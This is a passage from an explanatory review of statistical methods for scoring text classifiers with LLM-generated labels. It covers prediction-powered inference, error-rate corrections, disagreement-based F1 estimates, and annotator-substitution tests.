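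*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025), which estimates numbers of hate crimes, shows how an estimate based on a few human labels can go wrong. People checked 200 cases that neither the police nor the model had marked as hate crimes, and found none. The estimated number of missed hate crimes was therefore zero, with no uncertainty, and the model's F1 had a standard error of 0.02. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which could mean many missed hate crimes if there are many unmarked cases.

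A team can get more from its human labels by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, for example among messages that either the classifier or the labeller marked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the conditions for doing this with groups based on a model's confidence. The team must sample at random within each group and weight each group by its true size. The confidence scores do not have to be accurate, because they only determine the groups.

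### How many human labels it saves

With plenty of silver labels and the best λ, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the gold and silver scores. In the Italian example, that share is 0.24, so the team could get the same precision with about a quarter fewer human labels. Because the formula squares the correlation, a labeller that was consistently wrong would also save labels.

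Arawjo (2026) ran simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and concluded that a labeller is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels.

The early gains were moderate. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better, alongside human judgments of the same pairs. Adding GPT-4's judgments improved estimates of how often GPT-3.5 beat other models by as much as collecting up to 50% more human labels would have. The improvement in strength ratings for all six models was equivalent to having 20% to 25% more human labels.

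*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended the method to search results, where people judge single products but the score is for a whole query. On a public shopping dataset, they estimated precision at 4, the share of the first four results that are relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 more queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would have given. Another table in the paper lists 4.45 for the same labeller and 60,000 queries, which would mean no gain. The same table also lists 3.45 with only 300 extra queries, so there is probably a gain, but its size is uncertain.

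Divekar and Majumder also used the method at Amazon to choose between two ways of rewriting shoppers' queries. The method favoured the version that later won a live test. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) presents this as a confirmation, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Under the strict definition of relevance, the corrected estimate put the winner ahead by 60.3% to 59.4% for the first four results, but slightly behind for the first result and for the first two. The 100 human-labelled queries alone put the winner ahead on all three measures.

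A team comparing two models should score both on the same messages and correct the difference between their scores. In the translation data, Gao and colleagues found that using different texts for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. They also found that the standard significance test could produce too many false positives when there were few human labels. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable.

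### Why the saving is limited

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the labeller is no more accurate than the evaluated model, silver labels can at most double the effective number of human labels. In that case, a team with 400 human labels can do no better than with 800, even if it adds millions of silver labels.

Suppose a classifier and a labeller are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 messages. In the best case, the labeller is right about all 50 of the classifier's mistakes. The two then disagree on 100 messages, and the classifier is wrong on half of them. The squared correlation between gold and silver scores is 0.47, which makes each human label worth 1.9 human labels used alone. The gain would be smaller if the labeller also repeated some of the classifier's mistakes.

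The theorem covers scores that are averages of right-or-wrong marks, such as accuracy, so it doesn't strictly apply to F1. It also requires that:

- the human-labelled items are a simple random sample;
- the estimate is right on average;
- the silver and gold marks agree at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

On a yes-or-no task, the last condition means that the labeller's accuracy lies between 50% and the classifier's accuracy. A labeller more accurate than the classifier raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the classifier, each human label could be worth up to four. This higher limit is relevant to current LLMs because they outperform fine-tuned classifiers more often than GPT-4 did in 2023.

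In practice, the gains were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used several leading models to score others on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The best possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the labeller's probabilities instead of its single answer helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B scored the stronger Claude 3.5.

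Even a modest gain can be useful when the raw silver scores are misleading. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case in which several yes-or-no classifiers are right on every message that the labeller gets right. The better classifiers are also right on more of the messages that the labeller gets wrong, so they disagree with it more often. Silver accuracy therefore ranks the classifiers in the reverse of their true order.

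### Correcting from the labeller's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses only the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to an LLM that marks answers as right or wrong. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

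p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

of its answers. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the main example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 0.60, which is too high, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.84, which is too low. The correction returns the true values, 0.50 and 0.90. The raw score is accurate only for a model that is right 75% of the time.

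The team has to estimate the judge's two rates from human-checked answers, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 checked answers give an interval less than 0.1 wide when the judge accepts 30% of a model's answers. But this judge would accept 30% of the answers from a model that was never right, so the interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't fall below zero. For a model with 90% accuracy, their variance formula gives an interval about 0.1 wide with about 640 checked answers, half of them right and half wrong, or about 430 with the best split. Checking about 140 of the model's own answers by hand would give the same width without a judge.

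With a judge like this, the correction saves work only if the team reuses the two rates for many models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of right answers changes, as long as the two rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether the rates differ between models.

Fiedler summarised each judge by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions in mathematics and biology.

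| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers when the answers came from Gemma 3. This was true even of Mistral Large, so similarity between Gemma models can't be the whole explanation. In one subject, using the same rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

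In an invented example, model A is right on 65% of questions and model B on 70%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both, but it accepts 50% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's. The raw scores, 0.76 for A and 0.69 for B, already rank the models in the wrong order. If the team corrects both scores with the rates it measured on B, they become 0.80 and 0.70, so A's false lead grows from 0.07 to 0.10. The correction divides by J, so a lower J magnifies any mismatch between the models' rates.

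Using the same labeller error rates for flagged and unflagged messages can also distort F1. In the sample of 400 Italian messages, the labeller caught 65 of the 76 true complaints and wrongly marked 15 of the 324 other messages as complaints. Suppose the team uses these overall rates to correct the complaint counts separately for messages the classifier flagged and messages it didn't. The corrected total is right, at 1,900, but the estimate of true positives is 1,751 instead of 1,600, and F1 is 0.95 instead of 0.865. The correction replaces a raw silver score that was 0.075 too low with one that is 0.08 too high. The labeller and the classifier made 7 of the same mistakes, compared with about 2 expected if their errors were independent, so the labeller's error rates differed between flagged and unflagged messages.

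A team with an answer key has little reason to take this risk. Human labels for the 400 messages describe the messages, not a particular model's answers, so the team can reuse them to measure every classifier's silver error directly. The prediction-powered estimate also tends to be more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. According to Fiedler, PPI++ had the largest advantage over the error-rate correction when the judge was poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a compromise that uses limits on the judge's error rates instead of fixed values, and can let the rates vary between groups of items.

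### Estimating F1 from disagreement between copies

To estimate F1 in languages with no human labels, Du and colleagues measured how often their four copies of each model agreed. The idea is that copies tend to agree on easy inputs, where they are probably right, and disagree on hard ones.

The theory comes from a 2022 theorem about image classifiers by Jiang and colleagues. Under the theorem, the expected disagreement between two independently trained copies equals their expected test error if the copies as a group satisfy class-wise calibration. Class-wise calibration means that when a share q of the copies assigns an input to a class, the input belongs to that class with probability q.

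For example, on messages that 80% of the copies call complaints, two random copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If calibration holds, 80% of these messages are complaints. A random copy then misses a complaint with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.8, so its error rate is also 0.32. But if only half of these messages were complaints, the error rate would be 0.50 and the disagreement rate would still be 0.32.

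Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a team most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid. Du and colleagues cite Kirsch and Gal when discussing their own paper's limitations, and acknowledge that the theory gives no guarantee when the data changes.

The theorem also concerns error rates, not F1. Du and colleagues argue that F1 and accuracy rise and fall together if all else is equal, but this doesn't make F1 equal to agreement. They therefore fitted a straight line between the two on languages with human labels. They measured agreement as the number of keyphrases that two copies had in common divided by the total number extracted. To predict XLM-R's F1 in Japanese, they used four copies in each of the nine other languages and got

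F1 = 0.809 × agreement + 0.096.

The Japanese copies had an average agreement of 0.54, which gives a predicted F1 of 0.53, compared with a true F1 of 0.57. The line was fitted to 36 points, but they provide little more information than nine independent points would, because copies of the same model in the same language had nearly identical scores.

For XLM-R, the average error over all ten languages was 0.025. For Curie, it was 0.021 when the researchers used only European languages but 0.129 when they included Asian ones. The largest error was 0.288, for Curie in Japanese, where the predicted F1 was 0.448 and the true F1 was 0.160. Curie's copies agreed slightly more in Japanese (0.46) than in Spanish (0.41), even though the Spanish F1 was much higher, at 0.441. The Japanese copies must have been making many of the same mistakes, and measuring agreement doesn't detect shared mistakes.

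The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives the method's average error as 1.91%, "with some as high as 9%". The Japanese result is three times that maximum. The average is also hard to explain, because it is lower than every average the paper reports for a single model. The abstract's claim that disagreement beats silver labels by 13.8 points evidently comes from subtracting this 1.91% from the 15.7% the paper gives for silver labels.

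Predictions were also inaccurate on new kinds of text. XLM-R's predicted F1 was 0.02 too high on customer service conversations but 0.08 too high on tweets, where the model was weakest, with a true F1 of only 0.37.

### A fairer comparison with silver labels

Du and colleagues compared the two methods unequally. They fitted the disagreement estimate to human-labelled data from other languages but used the silver scores without correcting them. A team with human labels in other languages could use them to correct the silver scores too.

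The published scores are enough to try a simple correction, which raises a model's silver F1 in one language by the average amount that GPT-4's labels understated its F1 in the other three. For XLM-R in English, the errors in the other three languages were 0.291, 0.104 and 0.193, which average 0.196. Adding this to the silver F1 of 0.392 gives 0.588. The gold F1 was 0.705, so the correction reduces the error from 0.313 to 0.117.

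The table compares the average error of this correction with those of the alternatives. The third row is a baseline that uses no silver labels and predicts that the model's F1 will equal its average gold F1 in the other three languages.

| Method | Average error, XLM-R | Average error, Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Silver F1, uncorrected | 0.225 | 0.094 |
| Silver F1 plus the average offset from the other three languages | 0.102 | 0.028 |
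| Average gold F1 in the other three languages | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Disagreement, European languages | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Disagreement, European and Asian languages | 0.025 | 0.129 |

The correction removes more than half of XLM-R's error and most of Curie's. In English, it also corrects the ranking of the two models, with XLM-R at 0.59 and Curie at 0.51. For Curie, the corrected silver scores are almost as accurate as the disagreement method on European languages, so most of that method's apparent advantage came from using human labels in other languages.

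For XLM-R, disagreement is still far better than the corrected silver scores. Those scores are slightly worse than the baseline that ignores them, so GPT-4's labels added nothing useful about how XLM-R's quality varied between languages. The main problem is French, where GPT-4 was much better than in the other languages. The average offset is therefore too large for French and raises the estimate to 0.93, compared with a gold F1 of 0.77.

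The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the disagreement method had more languages to learn from and used a fitted line instead of a constant. Four languages are too few to fit such a line to the silver scores. For example, a line fitted to XLM-R's results in English, Spanish and Italian predicts an F1 of 1.32 in French, but F1 cannot exceed 1. Silver labels in all ten languages might have allowed a better correction, but Du and colleagues had GPT-4 results for only four.

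It would take a fairly large number of human labels in the target language to beat disagreement at its best. In the Italian example, F1 from 400 human labels alone would be off by about 0.024 on average, the same as XLM-R's disagreement estimate in European languages, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. But a random sample of human labels also gives an interval that shows how large the error could be, whereas the 0.288 error in Japanese could not be seen from the agreement scores.

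A team could combine the two methods, because the prediction-powered correction works with any automatic score. Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers from each classifier's confidence in its own answers, without a separate labeller, and corrected the estimates with a small labelled sample. This improved precision about as much as 50% more labels would have. Agreement between trained copies could replace that confidence score. If the copies shared many mistakes, as Curie's did in Japanese, the team could detect this in the human-labelled sample.

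## Whether a language model should count as the source of truth

The corrections so far all treat human labels as the truth, but some researchers think this places too much trust in annotators. If human labels are noisy and a strong LLM is consistent, a team might do better to treat the LLM as an oracle, a source whose answers need no checking. The silver F1 would then be the real score, and any difference from the gold F1 would come from the annotators' mistakes.

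### How reliable human labels are

Claims that LLMs label better than people date from 2023. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had GPT-3.5 label 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), Törnberg found that GPT-4 also outperformed human annotators at labelling political tweets, with no examples in its prompt.

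The GPT-3.5 study measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants, using only texts on which two assistants had agreed. The model beat another group of people on this measure, but it could not have beaten the assistants, because their labels counted as correct. It matched those labels on 59% to 83% of the texts in the four yes-or-no relevance tasks.

Gilardi and colleagues also found GPT-3.5 more consistent than human annotators. Two runs with little randomness gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two research assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. But both runs used the same model, so they could agree on a wrong label.

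Human labels have serious problems. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, lists inattention, burnout and standards that drift as annotators learn the task. Averaging labels from several annotators removes their errors only if there are many annotators and the errors don't lean in one direction. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use LLMs to do their tasks, so some of the labels a team buys as human labels may come from an LLM.

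Errors in the gold labels make a good labeller look worse than it is. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) distinguishes an LLM's agreement with the unknown true labels from its agreement with human labels. Suppose people are right on 90% of yes-or-no items, an LLM is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the items. A team that treated the human labels as correct would conclude that the LLM was wrong on 14% of items, nearly three times its real error rate.

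The problem can be much worse in extraction. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six LLMs mark spans such as factual errors in computer-written weather reports and propaganda techniques in news articles. Members of the research team then judged 216 of these spans without seeing which model had marked them. They rated 49.5% as correct and another 9.2% as partly correct. The correct spans overlapped only 24% with the human annotators' spans, or 51% ignoring category. Scoring against the human spans would therefore have counted many correct answers as mistakes.

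This is the best evidence that a low score can come from errors in the gold labels, but it doesn't make the LLMs a source of truth, because about half of their spans were not fully correct. The team also judged 108 spans marked by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, and rated 45% correct. These rates don't describe typical output, because the team sampled equally from common and rare categories. The comparison between people and LLMs is also rough, because the human spans came from only one of the two tasks.

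In both studies, the evidence against the human labels came from other people who were better trained or more careful. This evidence supports paying for better gold labels, or having an expert settle the items on which people and the LLM disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement between annotators was 0.1 to 0.4 higher for experts than for crowd workers.

The case for the LLM is stronger where the truth doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* mentions a study in which LLMs predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts. In such cases, the experimental results show which predictions were right, so a team should score its model against those results rather than against human or LLM labels.

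### When the human label is the target

For many tasks, no such outside fact exists. Suppose the company counts a request for a corrected invoice as a billing complaint because the same specialists handle both. Nothing in the message reveals this rule, so an LLM could reasonably label the request "other", but a classifier that does the same will send it to the wrong desk. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgment as defining the correct label for tasks without a ground truth.

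Supporters of the LLM can reply that the company should put the rule in the prompt, which often works. Cheng and colleagues found that refining guidelines over several rounds, rather than writing them in one go, raised agreement between LLMs and people by 0.1 to 0.5 in Cohen's kappa. They argue that an LLM needs longer instructions than a person because a person can ask about a doubtful case.

However, the company first has to compare the LLM's labels with human ones to find out which rules are missing. Annotators may also break the written rules, and the company must then decide whether labels should follow the rules or the annotators' habits. If they should follow the rules, a human label that breaks one is wrong, and the LLM's label may be better.

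Another objection is that when a fine-tuned model is right and the labelling LLM is wrong, the correct answer is scored as an error. The keyphrase experiment supports this objection. The best reply is that current LLMs often match or beat small specialist models, so such errors are less common. That may be true of a given task, but silver labels can't establish it, because the LLM that produced them always gets a perfect score against them.

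### Checking labels without a trusted benchmark

A team without human labels might ask a second LLM to check the first. This is circular if the two make the same mistakes, as LLMs often do. Hansen proposes a check that compares the label with the original text instead of with another label:

1. An LLM labels a passage, for example as "negative".
2. The LLM writes many new passages with that label, similar in topic, length and style to the original.
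3. An embedding model measures how similar the new passages are in meaning to the original.
4. The label fails if the similarity is lower than expected for a valid label. To find the expected range, the researcher repeats the comparison with generated passages in place of the original.

The method has two further requirements to guard against circularity. The LLM must give its own passages the intended label at least 90% of the time, and passages written for different labels must differ in meaning. Hansen acknowledges that an LLM could still pass both checks if it swapped positive and negative both when labeling and when writing, but considers this very unlikely.

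The test for differences in meaning looks weaker than intended. It measures the similarity between passages written for two labels, then compares that similarity with a range obtained by generating passages for the same two labels again. As described, about 95% of cases would pass even if the LLM ignored the labels when writing. In one example on a five-point scale, the "negative" passages were more similar to the "mostly negative" ones (0.639) than to the original text (0.620), but the two labels still passed the test as distinct. A more informative test would compare the similarity between passages written for different labels with the similarity between passages written for the same label.

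Hansen tried the method with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on sentences from financial news that people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative for investors.

| Sentences | Labels that passed Hansen's check | Labels that matched the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Annotators often disagreed | 68% | 65% |

In the first row, at least 10% of the labels matched a unanimous human label but failed the check, so failing the check is weak evidence of a mistake. Whenever Claude and the annotators disagreed, the annotators had chosen "neutral". Hansen argues that some of those sentences contained news that could move share prices, which is plausible, and that Claude's labels reflected that news.

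On five longer passages, every label on the simple three-point scale passed. Two labels failed on the five-point scale, and three failed when the task was to label the passage clear or vague. The check also showed that Claude had wrongly reported that a bank's filing discussed investments. The method can therefore help a team find badly defined tasks before it pays for any human labels.

Asking an LLM to write complaints and then label them can't show that it is using the company's definition of a complaint. If the company counts invoice corrections as complaints and the LLM doesn't, the LLM can still write typical complaints and recognise them afterwards. The method also fails when an LLM refuses to write the text, as it may with hate speech.

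### Whether the scores can be repeated

Many teams use LLMs that run on another company's servers. Cheng and colleagues warn that such models can behave very differently from one version to the next and that their owners retire them. If the labeller changes between two releases of the classifier, a rise in silver F1 could come from the new labeller or the new classifier.

The team can answer this objection by saving the labels. Saved labels are as fixed as human ones, and the team can score every later classifier against them. New messages still need new labels, but the team can have the new labeller redo some old messages to see how much its labels differ. The team can also use an open-weight model and keep a copy. In most of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested, open models such as GPT-OSS-120B could replace proprietary ones such as GPT-4o. Human annotators present the same problem,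 since they also leave or change their habits.

### The alternative annotator test

Instead of asking whether an LLM is an oracle, a team can ask whether it is as good as one more annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, turns this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
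2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the LLM, and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin ε from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
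5. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share. If it is, the LLM "wins" against that person.
6. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three trained annotators and an LLM label 100 Italian messages. The LLM agrees with the second and third annotators better than the first annotator does on 8 messages, worse on 10 and equally well on 82. The LLM therefore does at least as well as the first annotator on a share of 0.90 of the messages, and the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 0.92. Subtracting the margin of 0.15 lowers the annotator's share to 0.77, so the LLM clearly wins the comparison even though it did slightly worse.

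The choice of margin strongly affects whether an LLM passes. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four LLMs on ten datasets. With a margin above 0.3, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset, and with a margin below 0.05, nearly all failed. With the recommended margins, on nine of the ten datasets at least one of six LLMs passed under some prompt. Results also differed within a task. When describing photographs of skin lesions, the LLMs all passed on colour but struggled with shape.

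The test needs enough labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each, which made the winning rate uninformative. The newer AltRA-Test solves this problem by ignoring who wrote each label. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin.

### Why passing does not secure the F1

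A pass means the LLM is an acceptable substitute for one of these annotators, given the savings. But gold labels may be much more accurate than any one annotator's. If a typical annotator has an F1 of 0.80 against the gold labels and the LLM is equally good, the LLM should pass with enough items, but a perfect classifier would still score only 0.80 against the LLM's labels.

When people disagree a lot, the LLM can pass with very poor labels. In one of the ten datasets, crowd workers sorted pairs of associated words, such as "shark" and "sharp", into 16 kinds of relationship. Any two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed, although it matched the majority label on just 38% of the pairs. On another dataset, labeled by experts, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but failed.

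Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their test is also weak on rare categories. Suppose 5 of the 100 Italian messages are complaints, the three annotators agree on every message, and the LLM labels everything "other". It ties with each annotator on 95 messages and loses on 5, so the shares are 0.95 and 1.00. The LLM therefore beats all three annotators with any of the recommended margins, although its F1 is zero. Calderon and colleagues propose giving items in rare categories more weight. The AltRA-Test would also reject this LLM, because the test corrects agreement for chance. Replacing one annotator with the LLM would lower the group's agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

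Neither test involves the evaluated model, so neither can show whether that model makes the same mistakes as the labeller. Omar and colleagues also note that their test can't detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the human annotators. These mistakes make the silver and gold labels wrong in the same way, so they add nothing to the estimation error, but both scores misrepresent the model.

### Where each side is right

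Omar and colleagues applied the AltRA-Test to 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used the prompt that worked best for it. The results depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. In the table, an agreement of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

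| Dataset | Agreement among people | Agreement with one person replaced by an LLM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All 11 LLMs passed |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None passed |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None passed |

Supporters of LLM labels are right about tasks like the restaurant reviews, where people and LLMs understand the question the same way. There, even a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters applied that shared understanding more consistently than a typical annotator. Supporters are also right about some tasks with an independently known answer. On a set of small photographs with known contents, people were right 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

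The loneliness data is evidence against treating an LLM as the source of truth. People agreed almost perfectly, so their labels were not just noise, but every LLM labelled the texts differently from them. Treating the LLM as correct there would replace people's shared standard with the LLM's own. The same applies to labels that encode a company's own rules, unless the prompt contains those rules and human labels confirm that the LLM follows them.

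If people barely agree, neither their labels nor a language model's are a reliable source of truth. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because passing is then weak evidence that the labels are meaningful. Moderate agreement can also hide differences between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but three of the four failed for Latinx annotators when the researchers tested each of 13 demographic groups separately. A team scoring a safety classifier on such labels has to decide whose judgment the score should reflect before choosing a labeller.
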